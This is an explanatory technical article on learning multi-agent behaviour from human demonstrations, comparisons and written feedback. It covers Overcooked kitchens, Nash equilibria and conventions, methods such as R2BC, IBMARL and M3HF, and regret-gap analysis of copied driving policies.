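# Learning agent behaviour from human demonstrations and preferences in environments shared with other agents

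## What is different about learning from people when several agents share an environment?

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Someone has to write the rule that sets the reward, and for many ordinary tasks nobody knows how. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. A person who cannot write the rule can often still do the task, or at least tell a good attempt from a bad one. The agent can then learn from demonstrations, which are records of someone doing the task, or from human judgements of its own behaviour.

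Researchers developed most of these methods for an agent acting alone, but many of the places where people would like to use them contain other agents. A household robot shares the kitchen with its owner, and a car shares the road with other drivers. The other agents' actions affect the result, which changes both what the agent has to learn and what it can infer from a demonstration or a judgement.

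### Two cooks in a kitchen

Much of the research uses a small example from the video game *Overcooked*, in which players control chefs who share a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version with two cooks on a grid in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup served earns both players 20 points. At every timestep, each cook takes one of six actions: a step in one of four directions, standing still, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the cook. For example, a cook holding an onion and facing an empty counter puts the onion down. Games in the experiments last 400 timesteps.

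Five kitchens test different kinds of cooperation. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks keep bumping into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others. Coordination Ring makes both cooks travel between opposite corners of a loop. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter works better than carrying them round it, but this plan is not obvious.

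The usual model of a single learner is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called this view solipsistic because it can include other agents only as parts of the environment with fixed behaviour. A Markov game removes this restriction by having all the agents choose actions at the same time at each step. The next state depends on their combined actions, and each agent receives its own reward, which may also depend on those combined actions. Overcooked is the special case in which the two agents' rewards are always equal.

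A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A joint policy is one such rule for every agent. When the agents play, they leave behind a trajectory, the record of states and actions over one stretch of play, and the sum of an agent's rewards along it is that agent's return. Write $V_i(\pi)$ for the return that agent $i$ can expect when everyone follows the joint policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except $i$. The joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent gains by changing its own policy alone:

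$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'.$$

To measure how far a joint policy falls short of this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, take the most that each agent could gain by deviating alone and add these amounts up. The total is the Nash gap, which is zero exactly at an equilibrium. (Some authors take the largest single gain instead of the sum.)

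A Nash equilibrium can be a poor outcome. Suppose both cooks in Forced Coordination stand still whatever happens. Neither can serve a soup without the other, so neither can raise the score by starting to work alone. Their strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium with a score of zero.

There can also be several good equilibria. In Coordination Ring, the two cooks stay out of each other's way if both walk round clockwise or both walk round anticlockwise. Settling on one of these is a convention. Most later writers on convention start from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 analysis. As *Convention for One Thought* (2026) summarises it, a convention is a regularity of behaviour that solves a coordination problem within a group, and it is arbitrary in that another regularity would have worked if everyone had followed it.

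### Three ways to learn from one person

In behavioural cloning, a program learns from recordings to predict which action the demonstrator took in each state, much as an image classifier learns to label photographs, and the agent acts on those predictions. Carroll and colleagues cloned human cooks from about 16 games per kitchen. The clones sometimes repeated one action for ever, such as walking into each other, until the researchers added a rule that broke the deadlock with a random move. One general problem with cloning is that a clone has examples only for the states its demonstrator reached. A slip can take it into an unfamiliar state, where another slip is more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a clone that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the demonstrator's states can make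 as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps, because the first error can come at any step and lead to mistakes at every later step. With 400 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 160 mistakes, compared with 0.4 if errors did not compound. Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached, adds those answers to the data and trains again. The number of mistakes then grows in proportion to $T$, provided that the expert could recover quickly from a slip.

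Quadratic growth is less inevitable than people long thought. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that plain cloning can also achieve linear growth if it trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the clone more the lower the probability it assigned to the expert's action. The proof requires an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, a learner able to represent that expert's policy, and one set of parameters shared across all timesteps. Human cooks don't meet the first condition, because they sometimes act differently in the same state. For experts who act partly at random, Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, though not where mistakes are easy to recover from.

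Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward behind observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem and three algorithms for it. A learned reward can still apply in new situations. For example, a reward for serving soup is still useful in a new kitchen, where a list of moves from the old one would not be. However, many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. More plausible rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. If a cook always uses the left-hand pot in a kitchen where that pot is nearer, the cook may care only about soup, or may also like the left-hand pot, and no number of games in that kitchen will show which is true. Ng and Russell chose the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.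 This is a sensible way to break ties, but it adds no evidence about what the cook wants. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress that the reward stays unidentified even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. It helps to observe behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments, and their analysis relies on this.

Learning from comparisons suits tasks that a person can recognise but not perform. Christiano and colleagues used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. Three processes run side by side. In the first, the agent acts and adjusts its policy to raise the reward that a learned reward model predicts. In the second, a program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and a person says which is better. The third process fits the reward model to the answers collected so far. The person gives feedback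 on less than one per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, which made the method practical with deep neural networks.

The link between answers and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. If $R(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$, the probability that the person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(\tau_2) - R(\tau_1)\big)}.$$

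Equal returns give a probability of one half, and a return difference of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the recorded answers most probable. The formula uses only the difference between returns, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. The size of the difference represents how reliably the judge picks the better clip. Judges also make random mistakes, even in obvious cases. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten picks either clip with equal probability, which keeps every predicted probability below 0.95.

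Even with a single agent, it matters whether people demonstrate behaviour or judge it. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that an agent learning from demonstrations has difficulty outperforming its demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. Judgements avoid both problems, but someone has to keep answering questions while the agent trains.

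### What the other agents change

All three methods assume that some behaviour in a state is better than other behaviour, regardless of what other agents do. In a shared kitchen, which behaviour is better depends on the other cook. Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which a human cook stands near a finished soup and a stack of dishes, while a machine faces a pot that still needs an onion. The quickest plan is for them to swap jobs, with the human fetching the onion and the machine serving the soup. However, the human is visibly about to pick up a dish. If the machine expects a perfectly efficient partner, it goes for a dish too. That would be the best action if the human fetched the onion, but here the trip is wasted and nobody fetches the onion.

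How much harm such a misjudgement does depends on whether the agents' interests agree. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative game, an agent that plans for a perfect partner expects 8 points and gets 1, the game's worst result, when the partner blunders. An agent trained only against strong opponents can therefore face weak ones without harm, but this reasoning does not extend to an agent that has to work with people.

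If the other agents never changed their policies, these difficulties would be minor. One could treat the agents as part of the environment, as in Littman's solipsistic view, and use single-agent methods unaltered. Carroll and colleagues did something close to this when they put a behaviour-cloned model of a human in the simulator and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a second cook to work with it. This works to the extent that the real partner behaves like the clone. But real partners also learn, adapt to whoever they are working with, and eventually leave. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) cites this instability as one reason most existing imitation methods do not carry over to several agents.

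Sharing an environment affects the data as well as the training. A demonstration in a shared kitchen shows how to act well with one particular partner. An agent that copies it perfectly may not have learned what to do when someone behaves differently, and Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* that the resulting failure can be severe. Human judgements have the same weakness. If a clip shows a capable cook stuck behind a clumsy one, a low rating reflects how the pair worked together and gives little information about either cook.

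Several equilibria may also be equally good. A lone agent with two optimal policies can choose between them at random and lose nothing, but two agents that choose independently can lose a great deal. Suppose that in demonstrations from Coordination Ring, half the pairs go clockwise, half go anticlockwise, and no pair ever collides. A cook cloned from all of them starts off clockwise half the time, which matches the data. But if two such clones play together and choose independently, half their games begin with the cooks walking towards each other, which never happens in the demonstrations.

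Agents that learn together can settle on conventions that outsiders would not guess. Carroll and colleagues cite agents trained on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. The agents came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that different Nash equilibria of the same game can have different values, whereas all optimal policies for a single agent have the same value. Knowing that a group is playing an equilibrium therefore tells us less than knowing that a single agent is playing optimally.

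Conventions don't explain every failure to coordinate, though. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately by self-play, meaning that each practised only with copies of itself. In Counter Circuit, an agent scored 163 on average with its own copy and 59 with one of the others. The researchers then repeated the training but started games from a wide range of situations, including ones that arise when separately trained agents play together. The average score between different agents rose to 140, even though they had never practised together and so had no chance to agree on conventions. Most of the loss had come from agents freezing in unfamiliar states, a weakness also seen in behavioural cloning. The original game is therefore less suited to testing conventions than to illustrating them.

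Gessler and colleagues built a successor, OvercookedV2, which hides information from the players so that they must read each other's behaviour. In one kitchen, self-play agents scored 154 with themselves and minus 55 with strangers, and training from varied starting situations raised the score with strangers only to minus 17. Until recently, every published method did badly across these kitchens. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) report that language models which write a policy as a program, test it and revise it now lead in all six kitchens they tried. In that same kitchen, programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 138 with themselves and 137 with programs from its other, independent runs. General ability evidently helps a great deal in finding a convention that an independent copy will also find. These scores don't show that the programs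 would work well with people, and Chirra and colleagues call success between runs necessary but not sufficient for working with unseen partners.

Sharing an environment also raises the question of whose reward the agent should learn. This question is easy to miss in Overcooked, where both cooks receive the same reward. In a general Markov game each agent has its own reward, and a motorist who gains from a shortcut may slow everyone else down. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, extended reward inference to several agents in 2010, using a simulation of traffic signals at four junctions, two of them near a highway. They inferred a separate reward for each signal from its behaviour and had a central controller maximise a weighted sum of the four. The controller managed traffic better than the hand-written rules it had learned from.

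The weights set how much a minute's delay near the highway counts against a minute's delay in a side street. In Natarajan and colleagues' framework, the designer supplies them, and the researchers made them equal to keep the computation manageable. They could hardly have been learned by observing each signal separately, because each signal serves only its own junction and its behaviour doesn't show how to trade that junction off against another. The individual rewards are also harder to pin down than before, because quite different games can have the same observed equilibrium.

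Comparisons raise the same issue. Zhang and colleagues write the Bradley-Terry model with a separate reward for each player, so each pair of trajectories gets one comparison per player. One trajectory can then be better for the first cook and worse for the second. The model allows for this, but it doesn't determine which trajectory the group should prefer.

### Demonstrator, judge, partner, principal

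People have four roles in these systems. A demonstrator shows the behaviour. A judge compares or rates what agents have done. A partner acts in the environment alongside the agent, so the partner's choices affect the result. A principal is a person whose interests the agent is meant to serve.

In experiments, different people usually fill these roles. The players whose games Carroll and colleagues recorded were demonstrators, and the participants who later cooked with the finished agents were partners. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors as judges and gave them a one- or two-sentence description of each task. The contractors had no stake in whether a simulated robot did a backflip. That was the researchers' goal, so they were the closest to a principal.

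Outside the laboratory, one person may hold several of the four roles, or all of them. For example, someone might act as demonstrator by showing a kitchen robot how to make soup, as judge by criticising its first attempt, as partner by chopping onions beside it, and as principal by eating the result. Researchers model part of this situation as an assistance game, in which a person and an agent share one reward that only the person knows at the start. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case in which the person may only state preferences.

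A person's behaviour is harder to interpret when they hold several roles at once. Someone who is both demonstrator and partner may act to show the robot something or to get the task done. When the cook in the shared kitchen steps back from the pot, she may be teaching the robot to take turns or simply avoiding a collision, and the recorded trajectory is the same in both cases.

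## How do people show or judge behaviour when several agents act at once?

Most methods for imitating teams are designed for recordings in which every agent acts well at once. To demonstrate a task to three robots this way, a person has to control all three at the same time and coordinate their actions. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025) tried this in *R2BC* with two game controllers, steering each robot with its own thumbstick. Often the demonstrator attended to only one or two robots, or laid the controllers on a flat surface and worked the sticks with both hands.

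A judge only has to watch the agents, but it can be hard to tell which one deserves the praise or blame. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. For example, a capable cook may get little done because a clumsy one is in the way. If the judge blames the capable cook, training changes behaviour that was already good.

### Several people playing together

The most direct way to record a team is to give every agent its own human player, as Carroll and colleagues did with pairs of cooks. The recordings then show people adjusting to one another, which a lone demonstrator cannot show. However, larger teams need more demonstrators, who must all be available at once. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add in *Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance* that differences between demonstrators often make data quality uneven.

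Recruiting players online makes scheduling easier, but most simulators for training agents do not run as web experiments. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) presents two free tools that address this problem. CoGrid is a Python library for building grid worlds with several agents. On a graphics card, it can run 1,024 copies of a kitchen environment in parallel at a total of 5.6 million steps a second, which suits training. The same code runs in a web browser, though far more slowly. The Multi-User Gymnasium turns such an environment into an online study with instructions, waiting rooms, player matching, surveys and a log of every action. Any combination of people and trained agents can take part.

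A slow connection can make a fast game unplayable if every keypress has to reach a server before anything moves. The Multi-User Gymnasium can avoid this wait with a technique from online fighting games. Each player's browser runs its own copy of the game, applies that player's keypress at once and assumes the other player is repeating their last action. If the real action differs, the program returns to the last confirmed state and replays the steps since then with the correct actions. This requires an environment in which the same random seed and actions always produce the same result.

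McDonald and Gonzalez tested the software on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. These studies ran the games on a server, so they did not test the replay technique. Forty people worked in pairs, and each pair played 20 games in the Cramped Room kitchen. The researchers dropped two pairs under their rules on inactivity and leaving the page, which left 360 usable games. Each person played for about 15 minutes and earned between $1.50 and $3.00. In total, the games took about ten person-hours and cost 17 to 33 cents in pay per usable game. The pairs improved steadily as they played, so a clone trained on all the games would partly copy beginners.

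Another group played with a trained agent instead of a person. Their scores stayed flat, but the humans made a larger share of the deliveries over time. People divide the work differently with different partners, so recordings of people playing with a trained agent cannot simply replace recordings of two people. The software does not yet have chat or tools for collecting comparisons from judges.

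### Controlling one agent at a time

A lone teacher can control one agent while something else moves the others. Round-Robin Behavior Cloning, or R2BC, uses the partly trained agents themselves:

1. Each agent starts with its own untrained policy, which turns what that agent can sense into an action, and with an empty store of demonstrations.
2. The person controls the first agent for one episode while the others follow their current policies. The program saves only the first agent's observations and actions, in that agent's store.
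3. The person controls the second agent for the next episode, and so on through the team and round again.
4. At regular intervals, the program retrains every agent by behavioural cloning on its own store.

If $\mathcal{D}_i$ is agent $i$'s store of observations $o_i$ and actions $a_i$, retraining looks for the policy $\pi_i$ that minimises

$$\sum_{(o_i, a_i) \in \mathcal{D}_i} \lVert \pi_i(o_i) - a_i \rVert^2.$$

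In the early rounds, the teacher works alongside unskilled partners and has to avoid them and recover from their mistakes. The stored demonstrations therefore include examples of how to do both, which an agent trained by ordinary behavioural cloning lacks. Later demonstrations show how to work with more competent partners.

Mattson and colleagues tested R2BC on four tasks in a physics simulator. In Navigation, three agents travel to separate goals without colliding. In Balance, three agents raise a package that rests on a loose beam. In Buzz Wire, two agents joined to a ball by rigid links guide it down a corridor without touching the walls. In Transport, three agents push a package that is too heavy for one agent to push. A policy trained by reinforcement learning stood in for the human teacher.

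R2BC equalled or beat the main comparison method, joint cloning, on all four tasks. Joint cloning learned from synchronised recordings of the expert controlling the whole team. R2BC also did about as well as team versions of DAgger and DART (which adds noise to the demonstrator's actions), although both had an expert for the whole team.

The type of policy may explain some of this result. Joint cloning used one network to choose every agent's action, whereas R2BC trained a separate network for each agent. When Mattson and colleagues trained separate networks on the synchronised recordings, performance rose significantly in Balance and Transport and stayed about the same in the other two tasks. Retraining during collection also mattered. Results were unreliable in versions where the other agents stood still or moved at random throughout.

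For the physical tests, the researchers themselves gave 240 demonstrations by each method for each task in a simulator, then loaded the policies onto three small wheeled robots. In the navigation task, R2BC scored 3.25 times as much as joint cloning, but with only five starting layouts the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). It became significant when a supervisor could take over a stuck robot once or twice for three seconds. In the other task, pushing a long block, R2BC scored 5.9 times as much without supervisor help (p = 0.013). Each R2BC robot had learned from about 80 demonstrations of its own, while the joint set had 240 for the whole team. The gap partly reflects how badly one person steers three robots at once. The demonstrators also knew which method they hoped to support, and nobody has yet run a study with ordinary users.

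*Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback* (Mattson, 2026), a summary of Mattson's doctoral work, notes that R2BC depends on consistent demonstrations. If a teacher passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the policy that minimises the squared error above steers between the two and hits the obstacle. A single teacher can at least choose one convention and teach it to every agent, whereas separate pairs of players in Coordination Ring might choose different conventions.

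One person can guide several robots by switching freely between them, without following a fixed order. Ji and colleagues tried this in a game of hide-and-seek, where the person stepped in only when needed and clicked where a seeker should go next. A hand-written chasing rule moved the other seekers. The researchers first trained a network on 8,000 games played by that rule, then adjusted it using 40 minutes of human guidance. In simulated games with three seekers and three hiders, the best team caught all the hiders 84 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the chasing rule. With physical robots, it did so in 16 out of 20 games, compared with 11 out of 20 for the rule.

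Whether the guidance helped depended on how the network had been trained beforehand. It worked best with a network that had learned to predict the whole team's movements, and did not improve one that had learned to predict only its own seeker's. In a test with two seekers and one hider, 10 minutes of guidance improved the success rate by 22 per cent over a network without guidance, and 40 minutes improved it by 43 per cent.

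The robots can also request demonstrations themselves. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009), a robot pauses and requests a demonstration when its situation is unlike any in its examples, or when it cannot choose confidently between actions. A teacher with several robots can then attend to whichever one has made a request. The teacher still has to watch for mistakes that a robot makes confidently, and the method assumes that a robot can safely pause, which may not be true if, for example, it is carrying a beam with its teammates.

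### Adding reinforcement learning

Cloned policies seldom do better than their teacher, but reinforcement learning can improve them if a reward for the task already exists. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Brown, 2026) does this with a method called IBMARL. The method assumes that the team reward is known, so it uses demonstrations to help the agents find rewards that random exploration would rarely reach, rather than to infer the goal.

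Training starts from R2BC clones, which stay fixed. Each agent also gets a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning. At every step, both policies propose an action for each agent, so a team of three has $2^3 = 8$ possible combinations. Networks called critics estimate the reward each combination will lead to, and the program picks one at random, strongly favouring those with high estimates. One agent can therefore follow its clone while another follows its new policy.

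The new policies eventually have to work without the critics, which need to see what every agent sees. Training therefore pulls the new policies towards the clones' actions, with a strength proportional to

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big((Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{clone}})/\beta\big)},$$

where $Q_{\text{new}}$ and $Q_{\text{clone}}$ are the critics' estimates for the team following its new policies and its clones, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the pull responds to the difference. When the clones are much better, $g$ is close to one. As the new policies overtake them, it falls towards zero.

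In the results below, the demonstrators are programs. Higher scores are better, but each task has its own scale. In Balance, the score is the share of attempts that succeed.

| Task | R2BC clones | Demonstrator | Best rival | IBMARL | Steps for IBMARL to pass the clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −48.7 | −17.9 | −19.6 | −20.9 | 47,000 |
| Buzz Wire | −137.5 | −71.2 | −85.9 | −68.9 | 104,000 |
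| Balance | 0.287 | 0.372 | 0.014 | 0.423 | 2.33 million |
| Transport | 15.7 | 37.2 | 0.35 | 21.3 | 2.63 million |

Two of the three rival methods used the same demonstrations, and the third used none. In Navigation, the best rival finished slightly ahead, though it took 122,000 steps to pass the clones. In Balance and Transport, no rival passed the clones. IBMARL outperformed its demonstrator in Buzz Wire and Balance. Choosing separately for each agent made a clear difference only in Transport, where the clones were often right for some agents and wrong for others. Without separate choices, the Transport score was 15.3, about the same as the clones' score.

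One of the researchers also demonstrated Buzz Wire by hand in 24 episodes, 13 of which reached the goal. Learning from these episodes, IBMARL scored −87.7, compared with −109.4 for the best competing method and −143.4 for the clones. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one demonstrator on one simulated task. Larger teams would also need a way of choosing actions that needs less computation, since ten agents already have 1,024 combinations of actions.

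### Judging a team

The easiest judgement to give is a single label for the team, such as "the first clip is better". The learning algorithm then has to work out how much each agent contributed, which is the credit assignment problem. Labelling each agent separately gives three answers per pair of clips in a kitchen with three cooks, but the judge has to follow each cook and allow for what the others were doing. The question also needs careful wording. "Did this cook act better?" is about credit, while "Was this better for this cook?" is about the cook's interests. When all the cooks share one reward, the second question has the same answer for every cook, so it doesn't help assign credit.

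Judges can also work faster by comparing whole groups of clips. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a display that places similar clips together and lets a judge select two groups and say which is better. The program turns each answer into several pairwise preferences. Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning used this display and an ordinary pairwise one for 21 minutes each. The groupwise display produced 86.7 per cent more preferences, of which 10.8 per cent were wrong, compared with 12.8 per cent for the pairwise display. Some participants found the groupwise display more mentally demanding. The resulting policies scored 61 per cent higher on average, but the sample was too small to establish a difference.

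These clips showed a single simulated robot. Clips of a team would be harder to sort, because one agent may act the same way in two games while another acts differently. Judges can also mark particular moments in recorded play, as people did in a DeepMind project.

### Comments in ordinary language

A written comment can say which agent went wrong and what it should do instead. In the method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *M3HF*, a person comments at most five times during training. The agents practise for thousands of games and then stop. The person watches videos of their play and writes a comment. A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, splits the comment into instructions for particular agents or for the whole team. It then selects a reward template and fills in the details. For example, a comment that the red chef should fetch the onion becomes a reward that rises as the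 red chef gets closer to the onion:

$$R(s) = -\lVert \text{position of red chef} - \text{position of onion} \rVert.$$

Each agent trains on a weighted sum of the original reward and the rewards from comments. When a new comment arrives, the program reduces the weights of the existing rewards. After the next period of training, it checks the score on the original reward. If the score has risen, the program slightly increases the weight of the newest comment's reward. Otherwise, it reduces that weight.

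The main experiments used a version of Overcooked in which three cooks chop vegetables, combine them on a plate and deliver a salad. M3HF learned faster and scored higher than standard methods in all three kitchens and with both recipes. In the kitchen with a dividing counter and the harder recipe, it averaged 102.7. The average fell to 68.7 without the weight adjustment, and to 43.1 when the person commented only once, at the start. In another comparison in the same paper, M3HF scored 164.8 with the same kitchen and recipe after 400 rounds of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored 27.4 after 1,000 rounds, and the best of three hand-written additional rewards led to a score of 94.9. M3HF also won more often than the standard methods in simulated five-a-side football.

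Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how much harm bad comments can do. The final score is at least the starting score plus the gains from helpful comments, minus an amount that does not grow with the number of comments. The proof assumes that training finds a nearly optimal policy for each reward and that the program measures changes in score accurately. The limit is loose because, at the paper's settings, it multiplies the change in the reward by 200.

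To test this, the researchers simulated poor feedback in every round. Their example is a comment wrongly saying that the cooks have made two salads and have nothing to improve. Scores ended only slightly below those of ordinary reinforcement learning. But that comment gives the cooks nothing to do, so a harder test would be a specific, harmful instruction, such as sending all three cooks to the same knife. The safeguard also measures success by the original reward, so a person's request for something that reward leaves out can lose weight if following it lowers the score.

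The researchers also replaced the person with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model that could watch the videos. Its advice was vague, such as "improve coordination", and helped little. Much stronger models are now available, so this result is weak evidence of what a machine judge could do today.

### What the methods cost in human time

| Method | Human input | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Two people playing together | 10 person-hours for 360 usable games | Players online at the same time |
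| R2BC, physical robots | 240 demonstrations per task | Retraining between rounds |
| Switching freely between robots | 40 minutes | 8,000 games played by a hand-written rule |
| IBMARL, human demonstrator | 24 episodes | A known reward, and about 123,000 simulated steps to pass the clones |
| Groupwise comparison | 21 minutes per person | Clips that are easy to group, from a single agent so far |
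| M3HF | At most 5 comments, plus watching the videos | A known reward, and about 25,000 practice games |

These figures come from different tasks, and in R2BC and IBMARL the human demonstrators were the researchers themselves. None of the studies taught the same team both by demonstration and by judgement, so they cannot show which is the better use of a person's time. Mattson plans to combine demonstrations, corrections and preferences for robot teams, and to include trials with people.

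IBMARL and M3HF need very little human input, but both rely on a reward that someone has already written, which the owner of a household robot usually doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues suggest that IBMARL could use a reward learned from human preferences, so that one person could supply both the demonstrations and the goal. Judging behaviour would then take human time beyond the 24 episodes in the table.

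## Does copying demonstrations produce a group that works?

Suppose a program copies skilled players from thousands of recorded games, and none of those players could have gained by changing strategy alone. Whether the copies work as a group depends on whether the agents can later depart from the copied policy. Three robots with one owner run whatever policy the owner installs, so copying is about as reliable for them as it is for a single agent. Drivers who get their routes from a phone can take another road when it suits them, so copying can fail badly even when it matches every recorded action.

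### Copying several agents at once

Joint behavioural cloning treats the group as one agent whose action is the combination of everybody's actions. With few enough states, the clone can be built by counting how often each combination occurs in each state. If both cooks went clockwise in half of the recorded visits to some state, the clone sends both clockwise with probability one half. In Coordination Ring, this avoids the collisions between separately cloned cooks, because the joint clone never pairs a clockwise cook with an anticlockwise one. However, it needs something, such as a central program, to choose for both cooks at once. Cloning each agent separately doesn't need this, and works just as well if the experts made their random choices independently.

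Adversarial imitation lets the copies practise. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, extended it from one agent to many. The agents play, and for each agent a classifier called a discriminator learns to tell that agent's behaviour from the corresponding expert's. Each agent then uses reinforcement learning to fool its discriminator, and the cycle repeats. If $D_i(s, a_i)$ is the probability, according to agent $i$'s discriminator, that action $a_i$ in state $s$ came from the learner, training looks for

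$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\; \sum_i \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D_i(s,a_i)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^E}\big[\log\big(1-D_i(s,a_i)\big)\big] \Big),$$

where $\pi$ is the learned joint policy and $\pi^E$ the expert's. The designer can build in what is known about the agents' interests. Agents with a common goal can share a discriminator, two opponents can have exactly opposite rewards, and otherwise each agent has a discriminator of its own.

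Agents that practised through adversarial training did better than clones in two tasks. In one simulated task, a "speaker" that cannot move has to tell a "listener" which landmark to visit. Adversarial training with a shared discriminator reached the expert's level with 200 recorded games, while clones were still well below it with 400. In the other task, walking robots carried a long plank over bumpy ground after seeing only ten demonstrations on flat ground with heavier weights. The clones failed 39.8 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the adversarially trained robots.

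For competitive games, Song and colleagues had no direct measure of success, so they had the new agents play against clones. This test shows which method does better against a clone, but not how the agents would do against an opponent that had studied them for weaknesses.

### Three measures of success

In the notation of the first section, $V_i(\pi)$ is the return that agent $i$ can expect when everyone follows $\pi$. The value gap is the largest loss that any agent suffers when the group follows the learned policy instead of the expert's:

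$$\text{ValueGap}(\pi) = \max_i \big[ V_i(\pi^E) - V_i(\pi) \big].$$

A different question is how much an agent could gain by leaving the learned policy while everyone else keeps to it. The largest such gain is the regret:

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi) = \max_i \max_{\pi_i'} \big[ V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) \big].$$

The regret gap, which Tang and colleagues studied in Markov games, subtracts the same quantity for the expert:

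$$\text{RegretGap}(\pi) = \mathcal{R}(\pi) - \mathcal{R}(\pi^E).$$

When the agents choose their actions independently, $\mathcal{R}(\pi)$ is the Nash gap, defined here as the largest gain any agent can get by deviating alone, rather than the sum of those gains. An expert at a Nash equilibrium has zero regret, so the regret gap then equals the Nash gap. Tang and colleagues also allow a mediator, such as a routing app, that sends each agent a private recommendation and can coordinate these recommendations. An agent that deviates may use its recommendation to decide what to do instead.

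A group can have no regret gap and still perform terribly. The two cooks who stand still in Forced Coordination are at a Nash equilibrium, so their regret is zero. If the experts were also at an equilibrium, the regret gap is zero, but the value gap is the experts' entire score. Tang and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the regret gap is zero for every possible reward function, a far stronger condition. A policy with no value gap but a large regret gap is a more troubling failure.

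### A deviation that nobody recorded

For 9 steps, two drivers follow routes recommended by an expert, and each earns 0.5 a step. If driver 1 turned off onto a side road, the expert would send driver 2 the same way, which would jam the side road and leave driver 1 with nothing. Driver 2 also has nothing to gain by leaving the recommended route. Both drivers therefore stay on their routes, and the side road never appears in the recordings.

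A clone of the expert copies the recorded behaviour perfectly, but it has no examples of what to do once driver 1 is on the side road. If it happens to keep driver 2 on the old route, the side road stays clear and driver 1 earns a reward of 1 per step.

| Driver 1's total over 9 steps | Both drivers follow | Driver 1 turns off at once |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's recommendations | 4.5 | 0 |
| Clone's recommendations | 4.5 | 9 |

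The value gap is $4.5 - 4.5 = 0$. Under the expert, driver 1 does best by staying, so the expert's regret is 0. Under the clone, driver 1 gains $9 - 4.5 = 4.5$ by leaving. The regret gap is therefore 4.5, and over a journey of $H$ steps it would be $0.5H$.

Tang and colleagues split the gain from any deviation $\pi_i'$ into three parts, which shows where the trouble comes from:

$$\begin{aligned} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) = {} & \big[V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}^E)\big] \\ & + \big[V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}^E) - V_i(\pi^E)\big] + \big[V_i(\pi^E) - V_i(\pi)\big]. \end{aligned}$$

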